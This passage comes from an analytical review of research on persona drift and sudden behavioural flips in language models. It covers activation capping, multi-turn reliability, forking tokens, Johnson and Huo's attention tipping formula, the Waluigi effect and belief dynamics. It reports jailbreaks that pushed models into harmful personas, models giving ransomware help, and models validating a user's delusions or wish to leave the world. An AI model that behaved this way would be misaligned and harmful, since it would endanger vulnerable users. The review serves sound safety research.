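Lu and colleagues also tested whether a user's message predicts the position of the next reply. They converted about 15,000 user messages into vectors that represent their meaning and fitted a linear formula. The formula explained 53% to 77% of the variation (R²) in the next reply's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply.

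The models therefore seem to have little tendency to keep drifting on their own, and their position depends mostly on the user's latest message. Similarly, in the audit by Weilnhammer and colleagues, a calmer user message improved the next reply far more than a safer earlier reply did. But the earlier conversation shapes what the user writes, so it still matters indirectly.

An R² of 0.53 to 0.77 is less useful for forecasting than it sounds. The messages came from all four areas, and therapy and coding conversations lie far apart on the axis, so a formula based only on the subject would already do fairly well. The subject changes much less within one conversation. Suppose positions across all messages have a standard deviation of 10 units. With an R² of 0.65, the typical error is about 6 units (10 × √0.35). If the model usually moves 3 units between replies, the error is twice the size of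 the movement. The formula also needs the user's latest message, so it can predict only the next reply.

The link from position to harm is weaker still. In a separate experiment, the models first answered a harmless question while playing one of the 275 characters, then received one of 440 harmful requests, such as for help with a ransomware attack. The position during the first reply had a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful second replies, so it explained 15% to 27% of the variation. Replies from the assistant end were very rarely followed by harmful ones. A position far from that end could mean danger or just a harmless character. For example, an angel and a demon lie about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave harmful replies more often.

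These characters were also assigned by an instruction, so the correlation might differ for a model that had drifted over a long conversation with someone in distress.

### Activation capping

If drift contributes to harm, preventing it should make the replies safer. Activation capping is a way to do this while the model is running. At selected layers, it replaces the residual stream vector h with

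h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0),

where ⟨h, v⟩ is the position on the axis, τ is the lowest position allowed, and v has length one. If τ is 5 and the position is 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2v and the position rises to 5. If the position is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. Despite its name, the method sets a floor.

Lu and colleagues set τ near the average position of ordinary assistant replies. Capping at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80 cut harmful replies by nearly 60%. Scores on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall, which is impressive because a floor that high must also alter many ordinary replies.

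But the 60% reduction was measured on 1,100 jailbreak prompts that told the model to adopt a harmful persona, not on gradual drift. These prompts succeeded 65% to 89% of the time across the three uncapped models, so a 60% cut would still leave a success rate of roughly 26% to 35%. The researchers also appear to have chosen the layers and the floor by comparing results on these same tests, so the reduction may be somewhat smaller on new prompts.

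The evidence that capping stops drift comes from a few case studies. In one, a simulated user became convinced that they were uncovering a theory of AI sentience and mentioned that their family was worried. Qwen replied, "You're not losing touch with reality." With capping, it answered the same messages more cautiously. Replaying fixed messages isolates the effect of the cap, but a real user might have responded differently to the more cautious replies.

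All three models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and none of them reasoned before answering. Outsiders cannot compute the axis for a closed model such as ChatGPT, because doing so requires access to the model's internals.

### Drift in real coding sessions

The finding that coding conversations are stable may not extend to real work, which can go on for hundreds of turns. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) used 57 long sessions, mostly programming, that people had recorded with the coding tools Claude Code and Codex CLI. They copied a session at a chosen point, asked the model an unrelated question in the copy, such as what its favourite programming language was, and then discarded the copy. As a control, they asked the same question after meaningless filler text of the same length. A judging model scored each answer from 0 to 3 on how much it read like the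 standard assistant.

A model typically said it had no preferences after filler, but after a real session it might choose Python and praise it. Ding and colleagues gave one long session to 23 models, and the scores of 17 differed from their control by at least 0.3 points.

Across all the sessions, the change was already present at the first checkpoint and then shrank slightly. At the beginning of the long session, some models changed almost at once and others after tens of steps. Text from an unrelated session had a similar effect, which suggests that the models were picking up the tone of real work in general. According to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), Li and others had already shown in 2024 that Llama 2 70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself.

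The size of the effect in *ContextEcho* is much less certain than its timing. The main judging model's scores showed an average gap of 0.165 points across all sessions, but scores from five judging models differed even in direction, and the combined scores of two of them showed no clear effect. Simple measures such as reply length and the number of hedging phrases support some change in style. They don't show that the style is worse, because some changes, such as telling a programmer that Python is nice, are hardly undesirable.

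Ding and colleagues' results probably do not conflict with those of Lu and colleagues, because Ding and colleagues scored a model's wording, while Lu and colleagues measured its internal state. *ContextEcho* includes some of the newest models in any of these experiments. In tests from September 2026, Claude Opus 5 drifted by 1.20 points, GPT-6 hardly at all, and Claude Fable 5.1 by an amount in between. Newer models have not all become more stable in this respect.

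### Getting lost in conversation

Tasks with a checkable answer depend much less on judges. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split the instructions for 600 such tasks into parts. The tasks included programming, database queries and school arithmetic. In one problem, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he needs to have 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before the boy is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the numbers over the following turns. A small OpenAI model played the user and chose which part to reveal next.

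The experiment covered 15 models and more than 200,000 conversations. On average, models scored 39% lower when the information came in parts across several messages than when it came in the original instruction. Rewording explains little of this drop, because models still scored 95% as high as on the original instruction when all the parts were listed in one message.

They ran each task ten times per model and setting, and used the spread of scores to separate a loss of ability from a loss of reliability:

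A = 90th percentile of the scores,

U = 90th percentile − 10th percentile.

Aptitude (A) is how well the model does in a good run, and unreliability (U) is the gap between a good run and a bad one. When the instruction was split up instead of given in full, aptitude fell by 16% on average and unreliability rose by 112%. GPT-4.1's score fell from 82 to 71 in a good run and from 68 to 24 in a bad one. The model could usually still do the task, but its success on a given attempt depended much more on chance.

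Laban and colleagues trace the failures partly to early guessing. A model that doesn't yet have all the facts often fills the gaps with assumptions, offers a full solution, and keeps relying on it after the user has supplied the missing information. In a further test that supports this explanation, the user repeated everything in one message after the last part and asked for another attempt. GPT-4o then solved 76.6% of the tasks, compared with 59.1% without the repetition and 90.9% when the same list was the first message. The final message contained everything the model needed, so the earlier conversation lowered its success rate by at least 14 percentage points. GPT-4o recovered only about half of the loss in this test, which is close to the recovery test that Mehta and colleagues proposed for delusional conversations.

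Reducing randomness did not make GPT-4o reliable when it received the instruction in parts. With the full instruction, lowering its temperature from 1 to 0 cut unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 points. With the instruction in parts, unreliability was still around 30 points, even when the simulated user's temperature was also 0. Commercial models can give different responses to the same input at temperature 0, and early differences affect later turns.

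To test whether the damage builds up with length, Laban and colleagues split 31 tasks into two to eight parts. They concluded that the number of parts made little difference, but their figures for GPT-4o support this less clearly. Its unreliability rose from 19 points with one part to 49 with two and 71 with eight, while GPT-4o mini levelled off after three parts. A large share of the damage comes with the first split, but for GPT-4o at least, it seems to have kept growing with further splits.

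The effect persists in newer models. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team found an average loss of 33% in models from GPT-5 onward, though some lost only 10% to 20% in Python programming. The improvement over older models may be smaller than it looks, because The Decoder describes a comparison with the single-message list, and on that basis the old figure would have been about 36%. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reproduced a loss of at least 31%, then recovered 75% to 100% of it by training the models to handle instructions that arrive in parts. Developers therefore seem able to remove most of this weakness through training.

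These conversations are artificial because the simulated user never changes their mind or gives up. In a later version of the paper, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) call the experiment a stress test and argue that real conversations are probably harder. A more important limit for this report is that each conversation ended as soon as the model gave a correct answer, so the experiment could not have observed a correct answer turning into a wrong one. It does show that the form of a conversation raises the chance of failure.

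In *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025), Li, Krishnan and Padman kept only conversations in which the model's first answer was correct, then sent up to eight messages meant to make the model abandon it, such as an emotional appeal or a claim that an expert disagreed. Over 36,951 turns and nine models, the risk of a wrong answer rose sharply when the user's message differed a lot in meaning from the one before. The risk fell as these changes in meaning added up over the conversation.

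The first result fits sudden triggers better than slow wear. But the messages followed fixed templates, so a big difference in meaning may only reflect a switch to a more persuasive kind of pressure. Li and colleagues suggest that the second result reflects adaptation. It could also be a survivor effect, because only conversations in which the model is still right can continue long enough to cover a long distance.

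### Forking tokens

The sharpest recorded changes occur within a single reply. Bigelow and colleagues defined a forking token as one where substituting another likely token leads to a very different outcome. At each position in a reply, they tried every alternative token with a probability of at least 5% and had GPT-3.5 complete the reply 30 times from each.

In the question about Robin Tunney and Mia Sara, the fork came where the reply named an actress born on a certain date. Once the model had written "Mia", it based its answer on her. Other forks came at words that seem unimportant. In an arithmetic problem, the most common final answer depended on whether the model opened a bracket after the words "weekly consumption". Both of the resulting answers were wrong. The correct answer had been the most common at the start but had already disappeared by that point.

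A statistical test found at least one abrupt change in 43% of replies to general-knowledge questions and 63% of replies to a letter puzzle, but in none of the replies to a simple coin-flip problem. The test also counts changes for the better, such as a reply suddenly settling on the right answer, so these percentages do not measure shifts from good to bad.

With only thirty completions, the standard error is about 9 percentage points when half of them end in a given answer, so some of the smaller jumps could have been noise. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) checked this with 200 completions per alternative on 100 questions, and with 1,000 on a few, where the error falls to about 1.6 points. Most of the jitter disappeared. The mix of answers stayed flat or drifted slowly over long stretches, separated by a few sharp forks, sometimes at a single token. The pattern held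 in an ordinary model and in one trained to reason step by step, both with 8 billion parameters.

This is good evidence that sudden changes are not an artefact of sampling. But it comes from multiple-choice questions and fairly short replies, and neither paper tested for forks between safe and harmful advice.

### How slow drift can produce a sudden flip

Gradual and sudden change are compatible, because the reader sees only the words that the software picked and not the probabilities behind them. Suppose that a reply can open with either a safe word or an unsafe one, and that everything after it follows from that choice. Let the safe word's score start 0.9 above the unsafe word's and lose 0.2 with every turn. The usual rule for turning scores into probabilities then gives:

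| Turn | Safe score minus unsafe score | Chance of a safe reply at temperature 1 | At temperature 0.1 | With greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 71% | over 99% | 100% |
| 4 | 0.3 | 57% | 95% | 100% |
| 5 | 0.1 | 52% | 73% | 100% |
| 6 | −0.1 | 48% | 27% | 0% |
| 7 | −0.3 | 43% | 5% | 0% |

The model's internal state changes by the same small amount at every turn. With greedy decoding, the user sees five safe replies and then only unsafe ones. At temperature 1, the risk of an unsafe reply rises slowly, but each reply is still either safe or unsafe, so a single transcript would still look abrupt.

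One of Lu and colleagues' case studies falls in the middle of such a range, with behaviour improving rather than worsening. A jailbreak had made Qwen play a broker who sold inside information, and several ordinary how-to questions then moved its position back towards the assistant end. When the user next asked how to get a fake passport, Qwen refused in about half of the reruns. Anyone who read only one rerun would have seen either continued compliance or a sudden recovery, although the preceding conversation was the same in all of them.

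In another case, Llama's position declined slowly while a simulated user grew attached to it. Its replies were cautious at first, later claimed a special bond, and finally endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind. Slow drift may have crossed a threshold, but the user's latest message was also far more alarming than the earlier ones, and Llama might have handled it badly even at the first turn. None of these experiments separated the two explanations by sending that message in a new conversation and rerunning each turn of the original, which would apply Bigelow and colleagues' method to turns instead of tokens.

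The evidence supports both sudden shifts and gradual drift, but at different scales. Sudden forks within a reply are well established, at least for factual answers from older or smaller models. Over many turns, the internal state drifts in some kinds of conversation, while style in coding sessions changes early and then stays much the same. It remains unclear whether the risk of a harmful reply usually climbs slowly or jumps. A developer could extrapolate a steady climb several turns ahead, but would have much less to extrapolate from if the risk depends mainly on the user's next message, as Lu and colleagues' results suggest.

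## Theories of why output flips

A good theory of these shifts would predict whether the risk of bad output rises slowly or jumps suddenly, and explain why. Two theories are precise enough to make numerical predictions. Johnson and Huo attribute flips to the way attention averages over earlier text, and in their theory a run of good outputs can cause a bad one. In the rival theory, the model infers from the conversation which character it is playing. Good outputs are evidence of a good character, so they should normally make a flip less likely.

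### A single attention head

Johnson and Huo (2025), in *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior*, start from one attention head and a handful of content types. Here, A is the prompt, B is desirable output and D is undesirable output, as in later papers (Johnson and Huo use G for good and B for bad). Each letter can stand for a single word or for a basin, which is a group of outputs with similar meaning. A vector represents each basin, usually the average of the vectors of its phrases.

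The head forms a weighted average, called the context vector c, of everything in the conversation so far. The next output is whichever of B and D has the larger dot product with c, so the choice is not random.

At the start the conversation contains only A, and c equals A. If A·D is larger than A·B, the first output is already undesirable. Suppose instead that B wins, and that the model has now produced B n times. The latest item is a B, so the head compares B with each item in the history. The prompt gets a weight proportional to e^(A·B), and each B gets a weight proportional to e^(B·B). The context vector is therefore

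c = [e^(A·B) A + n e^(B·B) B] / [e^(A·B) + n e^(B·B)].

D wins when c·D is larger than c·B. The bottom of the fraction is positive and the same on both sides, so it cancels, leaving

n e^(B·B) B·(D − B) > e^(A·B) A·(B − D).

The right side is the prompt's pull towards B, which stays the same. The left side is the pull of the accumulated B's towards D, which grows with every output. Solving for the n at which they balance gives

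n* = [A·(B − D)] / [B·(D − B)] × e^(A·B − B·B).

Rounded up to a whole number, n* is the number of desirable outputs before the first undesirable one.

Desirable text (B) can pull the output towards undesirable text (D) because a dot product depends on length as well as direction. If D's vector is longer than B's and points in a similar direction, B·D can be larger than B·B, and B-type text then pulls the output more towards D than towards more B. This could not happen if the two vectors had the same length, and a run of B's could then never end in a D. The theory of delayed flips therefore depends on undesirable content having the longer vector.

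### Immediate, delayed or no flip

The signs of two quantities determine what happens.

| Prompt favours | B-type text favours | Result |
|---|---|---|
| D (A·D > A·B) | either | Immediate flip, n* = 0 |
| B (A·B > A·D) | D (B·D > B·B) | Delayed flip after n* outputs, rounded up |
| B (A·B > A·D) | B (B·B > B·D) | No flip |

In the last case the formula gives a negative number, which cannot be a count. Each further B increases B's lead, so the output stays desirable however long it runs.

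Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*, add that D·D must be larger than B·D for the bad output to continue once it has begun. This is always true after a delayed flip, because B·D can exceed B·B only if D is longer than B, which also makes D·D larger than B·D. The simplified head therefore never recovers from a delayed flip by itself, although new text from the user could change the balance.

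### A worked example

Take B = (0.8, 0), D = (0.9, 0.5) and A = (0.4, −0.6). Then A·B = 0.32, A·D = 0.06, B·B = 0.64 and B·D = 0.72. The prompt favours B by 0.26, while each B favours D by 0.08. The formula gives

n* = (0.26 / 0.08) × e^(0.32 − 0.64) = 3.25 × 0.726 = 2.36,

so the first D should follow three B's. Going through the steps one by one confirms it.

| B's so far | Prompt's share of attention | c·B | c·D | Next output |
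|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.320 | 0.060 | B |
| 1 | 42% | 0.505 | 0.442 | B |
| 2 | 27% | 0.555 | 0.544 | B |
| 3 | 19% | 0.578 | 0.591 | D |

Inside the head, the prompt's share of attention shrinks smoothly, and D gradually catches up with B. Only the output changes abruptly, as in the earlier example of slow drift under greedy decoding.

At a temperature of 1, the flip would hardly be visible, because the chance of D would rise only from 44% at the first step to just over 50% after three B's. A sharp change requires a very low temperature or much larger gaps between the dot products than these short vectors produce.

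The example also works only if the model has to choose between B and D. The dot product of A with itself is 0.52, which is more than A·B, so a model that could also produce A, the same type of text as the prompt, would do so at every step and never reach B or D. In the simulated legal brief by Restrepo and colleagues, A was an allowed choice and the first two outputs were of type A, but this was because the unsettled legal question in the prompt counted against B more than against A.

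### How easily the forecast changes

If the prompt moves slightly, to A = (0.4, −0.3), its dot product with B is still 0.32, but its preference for B over D falls from 0.26 to 0.11. The formula gives 1.375 × 0.726 = 0.998, so D should follow a single B. D does follow, but only narrowly, with c·D at 0.50545 and c·B at 0.50538.

A tiny change to the attention calculation reverses that result. Real models divide the dot products by a constant before turning them into weights. Johnson and Huo include this constant as an effective temperature, T_eff, which is separate from the temperature a user can set:

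n* = [A·(B − D)] / [B·(D − B)] × e^((A·B − B·B) / T_eff).

The examples above use T_eff = 1. At T_eff = 1.01, n* is 1.002, and the model produces two B's instead of one. GPT-2's heads have 64 dimensions, so they divide by the square root of 64, which is 8. With T_eff = 8, the forecast for the second prompt is still two B's, and the forecast for the first rises from three to four.

The count is even more sensitive to the vectors for good and bad output. With the original prompt, reducing the first entry of D from 0.9 to 0.85 raises the forecast from three B's to six. At 0.82 the forecast is fourteen, and at 0.8 no flip is forecast. This is because the formula divides by B·(D − B), the difference between two nearly equal numbers, so a slight error in estimating either vector can change the forecast greatly.

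The length of the vectors also affects n*. If every vector in the first example were ten times as long, all the angles and the ratio of 3.25 would stay the same, but the exponent would go from −0.32 to −32. n* would then be practically zero, and D would follow a single B. If the prompt were more similar to B than B is to itself, the same change would make n* extremely large.

The choice between rows of the regime table is less fragile because it depends only on signs, which don't change with T_eff or with scaling up all the vectors. Forecasting whether the output will flip "at once" or "later" is much safer than forecasting that it will flip at the third sentence, at least when the two dot products are not nearly equal. Johnson and Huo treat an error of one in n* as within the expected accuracy. That is reasonable when n* is twenty, but in the second prompt above it covers everything from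 an immediate flip to two good outputs before the flip.

### What earlier text does

A real conversation contains more than one prompt. The general formula replaces the top of the fraction with a sum over each earlier piece of text P:

Σ (P·B − P·D) e^(P·B / T_eff).

Text that favours D adds a negative term and makes the flip happen sooner, while text that favours B delays it. Text resembling B also has a larger effect, because the head gives it more attention. In the paper's example, the conversation so far is A, C, C, A, with A = (0.4, −0.3). If C is (0.2, 0.2), which leans towards D, the output is one B and then D.

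Johnson and Huo argue in their first paper that being polite to a chatbot has a negligible effect on when it goes wrong. Words like "please" have little to do with the subject, so their vectors should be nearly at right angles to both B and D. Their dot products are then close to zero, and they add almost nothing to the sum. The argument follows from the formula, but it assumes that polite words don't change how the model processes the rest of the message.

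The sum also shows that Restrepo and colleagues misinterpret their legal example. They call the unsettled legal question the main destabilising element, which draws the model towards fabrication. But their vector for the question is (−0.2, −0.2), and its dot product is −0.16 with B and −0.28 with D, so it favours B. With the question in the prompt, their simulation produces six pieces of correct reasoning before the fake case. Without it, the same arithmetic gives only two. Johnson and Huo use the same vector as an example of content that delays a flip. The advice to be careful with unsettled questions may well be right, but the simulation doesn't support it.

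The order of earlier messages does not affect this sum, so shuffling the conversation would leave n* unchanged once the output has begun with a B. Yet in the same paper's conversations with GPT-2, the order of earlier content affects the answer. Real models represent order through positional encoding, which the formula leaves out.

### From spreading attention to many layers

In April 2025, Johnson and Huo described the cause as "attention spreading so thin it suddenly snaps". This is only partly accurate. Each B gets less attention as the output grows, but the B's together get more, and their combined share rises from 58% to 81% in the worked example. The attention to the prompt, which had kept the output desirable, does become thin.

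That paper calls its formula exact, which is true for the simplified head. A numerical run of the same head must therefore agree with the formula, so agreement doesn't show whether the formula holds for a real chatbot. The simplified head omits the learned matrices that a trained head applies to vectors before comparing or averaging them. Because of these matrices, a real head may attend strongly to text that is nothing like the current text. For instance, it might always attend to the previous word.

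Without the matrices, the formula uses A·B to set both how much attention the prompt receives and how strongly the prompt favours B as the next output. In a trained model, these quantities are separate, so a prompt could receive a lot of attention while favouring D, or very little while favouring B.

Johnson and Huo (2025), in *Multispin Physics of AI Tipping Points and Hallucinations*, restated the theory in terms of magnetism, with each token as a spin and the context vector as the average magnetisation, but kept essentially the same formula. The more important addition was a ten-layer simulation that included the residual stream, non-identity matrices and layer normalisation, which rescales vectors to a standard size. The vectors for A, B and D moved closer together as they passed through the layers, while those for an unrelated type, C, moved away. Johnson and Huo suggested that the last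 layers of a large model might therefore resemble their small diagram, even if the first layers do not. Their single simulation, which started from vectors they chose, shows that this is possible but doesn't establish it for trained models.

The published version, *Simple picture of how output from ChatGPT-like AI shifts* (Johnson and Huo, 2026), argues that further layers amplify the mechanism. In models whose internals anyone can inspect, the gaps between competing dot products grew by a factor of up to 617 from the first layer to the second-to-last. This matters because the gaps in the worked example were too small to produce a sharp flip at ordinary temperatures. But each layer adds to the residual stream, which often makes vectors longer, and longer vectors produce larger dot products. So a growing gap is not by itself evidence that the model is separating good content from bad.

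In May 2026, Johnson and Huo tested how much the parts of a layer missing from their attention-only model matter. They put their small set of vectors through one complete simulated layer, with ten heads, normalisation, the residual stream and the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. All 50 runs, each with different random weights, reached D within 12 steps, and 40 reached it at step five, compared with step four for attention alone. However, the random weights were small disturbances of simple matrices and kept the original geometry largely intact. The test shows that the mechanism survives small disturbances, but trained weights may be nothing like the weights tested.

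Huo and Johnson took the last step in July 2026 with a theory for any number of layers. They keep the residual stream but again leave out the learned matrices, so the vector at the latest position is always a mixture of A and B, whatever the number of layers. If f is the prompt's share of the mixture, the output flips to D when f falls below

f* = B·(D − B) / [A·(B − D) + B·(D − B)].

In the worked example, the critical share is 0.08 / 0.34, or 23.5%. This is consistent with the earlier table, where the prompt's share was 27% when the output was last B and 19% when it switched to D. The critical share does not depend on depth. Adding layers only changes how quickly the prompt's share falls as the output grows, and a single layer without the residual stream gives the original formula.

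The forecast for the same prompt depends on which parts of the model one includes. With one layer, including the residual stream adds the latest B's own vector to the average, which halves the prompt's share. The share is then 21% after a single B, already below the critical share, so D appears after one B instead of three. With a second layer of the same kind, D appears after two Bs.

Huo and Johnson conclude that extra layers delay the flip because each one adds more of the prompt to the mixture, but their inequality shows only that the total amount of prompt grows. The mixture as a whole doubles with each layer, so the prompt's share might still fall. The conclusion holds if earlier positions always contain a larger share of the prompt than later ones, because averaging over them can then only raise the share at the latest position. This is true in the two-layer example and seems likely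 in the simplified model generally.

The length of the delay depends on how widely the heads spread their attention. If each position attends almost entirely to one other position or to itself, later layers add little. In the simplified model, about five layers had nearly the same effect as twenty. If attention is spread evenly, each layer mixes in more of the prompt, and n* grows without limit as layers are added. Huo and Johnson call this spread "disorder" and measure it by entropy, which is highest when all the weights are equal. A forecast for a particular model would have to include its disorder at every layer.

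The explicit threshold still applies only to a model with one attention head per layer and no learned matrices, normalisation, MLP or positional encoding. To check whether attention alone could be enough to cause tipping, Huo and Johnson removed the MLP and normalisation from GPT-2 and found that its output still tipped. But it tipped into repeating itself, which is very different from endorsing a delusion. The theory also has no separate term for post-training, which matters only by moving the vectors. Johnson and Huo argue that post-training might move B and D far enough apart to prevent a particular flip, but could never remove the competition between them. Such competition exists in any system that chooses between outputs by comparing scores, and its existence doesn't indicate how often the undesirable output would win.

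### The Waluigi effect

*The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, a 2023 blog post by Nardo, presents a rival to the physics-based account that draws on fiction. It describes a language model as a simulator of the people and characters whose writing it was trained on. In this account, the model continues a conversation as a mixture of all the characters who might plausibly be speaking, and each new line makes some of them more likely and others less.

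Suppose a developer instructs a chatbot to be polite and honest. The resulting conversation could fit either a character who really is polite and honest or one who is only pretending. Nardo calls the sincere character a luigi and its opposite a waluigi, after the video-game hero and his villainous double. Stories often contain characters who turn out to be the opposite of what they seemed, and rules often appear in text next to examples of people breaking them. A model trained on that text might therefore learn to expect the opposite of what its instructions describe.

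Nardo then makes a stronger claim, that the bad characters are "attractor states" and that a conversation will end up in one if it goes on long enough. A pretender can behave well for a long time, so good behaviour never rules one out, but a single bad line rules out a sincere character, who would never behave badly. Nardo's evidence is a collection of conversations in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot turned hostile and was never seen turning friendly again. People collected these conversations because they were striking, so they are poor evidence of how often a chatbot recovers.

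A reader found an error in the argument, and another made it concrete with an example. Let a sincere character always produce a good line, and let a pretender produce a good or a bad line with equal chance. At the start, the two characters are equally likely. Each good line is twice as likely from the sincere character, so it doubles the odds of sincerity. After n good lines,

P(next line is bad) = ½ × 1 / (1 + 2ⁿ).

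The chance that the next line is bad is 25% at the start, 10% after two good lines and 0.05% after ten. Even in an endless conversation, the chance of ever seeing a bad line is only 50%, because in half of conversations the character is sincere. Nardo replied that the objection was probably right about the mathematics.

Others defended the original claim by pointing out that a model can process only a limited amount of text. If it can process only the last ten lines, the probability of a pretender never falls below 1 in 1,025, so a bad line must come eventually. In the example, though, this would take about 2,000 lines on average, and the wait roughly doubles with each line added to the limit. A modern chatbot can process thousands of lines, so the limit can't explain flips in ordinary conversations. Nardo later withdrew the claim that the change was inevitable, but maintained that the move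 to a bad character could be sudden while the return would be slow.

The post contains no controlled measurements, so it is mainly of historical interest. But in the example from the comments, each good output makes the flip less likely. This is the clearest contrast with Johnson and Huo's delayed regime, where each good output brings the flip closer.

### Belief dynamics

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, turned the general idea into a formula and tested it. (Bigelow also led the work on forking tokens.) They treat the model as holding a degree of belief in a concept, such as the idea that it is playing a psychopath. By Bayes' rule,

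log(odds after the text) = log(odds before) + log(strength of the evidence).

If each example in the conversation were equally strong evidence, the last term would grow in proportion to the number of examples, N. Earlier experiments had found that extra examples count for less and less, so Bigelow and colleagues use N^(1−α), where α sets how fast the returns diminish. They also include activation steering, in which a researcher adds a vector to the model's internal state, much as Lu and colleagues pushed models along the Assistant Axis. Steering with strength m shifts the starting belief. The complete formula is

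log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α),

where b is the starting belief, a is the effect of steering and γ is the strength of one example. The concept becomes more likely than not when the log-odds pass zero, which happens at

N* = [−(a·m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α)).

Suppose, for illustration, that b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, with no steering. The model's chance of answering in character starts at 2% and rises to 12% after 4 examples, 50% after 16 and 88% after 36. It rises slowly, then faster, then slowly again, but much less abruptly than a greedy head flips. The threshold is also sensitive to the starting belief, rising from 16 examples to 25 if b = −5.

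To test this, Bigelow and colleagues used five sets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions about whether the model would say a given statement. Each set belonged to a persona: a psychopath, a Machiavellian, a narcissist, a moral nihilist and someone who believes life has no meaning. They filled the conversation with up to 128 questions already answered in character, then measured the probability that the next answer would match the persona. The main results are for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, but they also tested similar-sized models from the Qwen and Gemma families.

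For steering strengths left out of the fitting, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities, averaged over the five personas. The predicted and observed crossover points had a correlation of 0.97. Weak steering in either direction shifted the whole curve towards fewer or more examples, as the formula implies. A different task, in which the examples swapped the labels for positive, neutral and negative sentences, gave similar results.

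These results are impressive, but the forecast is easier than the one Johnson and Huo attempt. Bigelow and colleagues fitted four numbers to the model's behaviour, then predicted its behaviour with the same kind of examples at other steering strengths. Johnson and Huo try to predict a flip from the vectors alone, without first observing any flips. The belief formula also describes averages over many different sets of examples, so it gives the crossover for a typical conversation rather than a particular one. The pattern did not hold under very strong steering, and steering had no clear effect in one other small model, phi-4-mini.

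This experiment differs from a real behavioural shift mainly because the researchers wrote the bad answers into the conversation themselves, as someone attempting a jailbreak might. They did not show a model that had been answering well changing by itself. For the belief account to explain such a change, there must be some other source of evidence for the new character. In Allan Brooks's conversation, for example, the early flattery might have been weak evidence that the speaker was someone who encourages grand ideas, with each reply adding a little more. This is plausible, but nobody has measured it.

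### How to tell the accounts apart

The two accounts may be partly compatible. The model has to compute a belief about the current speaker somehow, and attention is an obvious way to collect the evidence. The accounts also often make the same predictions. Undesirable text earlier in the conversation should make further undesirable text more likely, either because it pulls the average towards D or because it is evidence of a bad character. Johnson and Huo found this pattern in the Stanford chat logs and argue that no competing account predicts it, but the belief account predicts it too. Both accounts also predict a result from the mental-health audit by Weilnhammer and colleagues, in which replacing a harmful reply with a safer one improved the replies that followed.

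The attention formula and the belief account make different predictions about how earlier good replies affect later output. To test them, a researcher could insert zero, two, five or ten clearly honest and safe replies into the same conversation, send the same final message each time, and measure the probability of an undesirable answer. In the delayed regime, the attention formula predicts that this probability rises with the number of good replies. The belief account predicts that it falls, or at least doesn't rise, because an honest reply is not evidence that the speaker is dishonest.

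The researcher would have to measure the vectors beforehand and choose cases in which B·D is larger than B·B, since in the no-flip regime good replies should help on either account. A control conversation should contain neutral text of the same length, in case length alone makes the model worse. The researcher would also have to insert the good replies, because conversations that reach ten good replies by themselves are likely to be more robust.

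A rising risk would be hard to reconcile with the belief account unless the good replies contained some hint of pretence. Since one could always claim afterwards that the good replies had suggested Nardo's pretender, the researcher could first have independent readers, or a separate model, judge which character each inserted reply suggests. If they judged the replies sincere and the risk still rose, the result would favour the attention formula over the belief account. If the risk fell where the formula predicted a delayed flip, its central idea that good output wears down its own advantage would be wrong for that model.

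## Tests of the attention formula

In May 2026 Johnson and Huo reported six tests of their formula, using open models, a simulation, published audits and the Stanford chat logs. The main result is that the formula correctly classified 19 of 21 flips as immediate or delayed. The most direct test of the theory would be to add good replies to a fixed conversation and see whether a flip becomes more likely, but none of the six did this.

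### Nineteen out of 21

The seven models in this test were two versions of GPT-2, two OPT models from Meta and three Pythia models from EleutherAI, a research group. They range from 124 million to 12 billion parameters. Each model was asked whether the Earth is flat, whether vaccines are dangerous, and whether it is fun to hurt people.

For each question, Johnson and Huo ran six desirable phrases (such as "The Earth is round") and six undesirable ones through the model. They averaged each set's vectors at the second-to-last layer to get B for the desirable phrases and D for the undesirable ones. The model then produced one token with greedy decoding, and the question plus that token gave the vector A. If A·D was at least as large as A·B, they forecast an immediate flip. Otherwise, they used the formula to calculate n*.

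Guessing by coin toss would get 19 or more right only about once in 9,000 tries, but it is a weak baseline because most shifts in behaviour were immediate. In February 2026 Johnson and Huo had run the test on the six smaller models, where the formula got 16 of 18 cases right and always guessing "immediate" got 13. A method with a 13 in 18 chance of being right each time would get at least 16 right about 9% of the time. Comparing the two methods case by case gives even weaker evidence for the formula. It got three more cases right, so at best the methods disagreed in only three cases and the formula was right in all three, which would happen by chance one time in eight.

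The May test added only Pythia-12B, the largest model, and the formula seems to have predicted that model's three cases correctly. If those flips were immediate, the constant guess was also correct for them. These calculations also treat the cases as independent, although all the models answered the same three questions and some came from the same developer. Huo and Johnson list the dependence between cases and the excess of immediate flips as caveats.

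A more basic problem is that the test can't show a forecast of an immediate flip to be wrong. In the February methods, the observed flip is the first step at which A·D is at least as large as A·B, with A recomputed after each new token. At the first step, this is the same inequality that produces the forecast of an immediate flip, applied to the same vector. Errors can arise only in the remaining cases, if the formula forecasts a delayed flip that never comes or misses one that does. Huo and Johnson used the same kind of internal measure for the seven-model result, so much of the 19 out of 21 seems to be built into the definitions.

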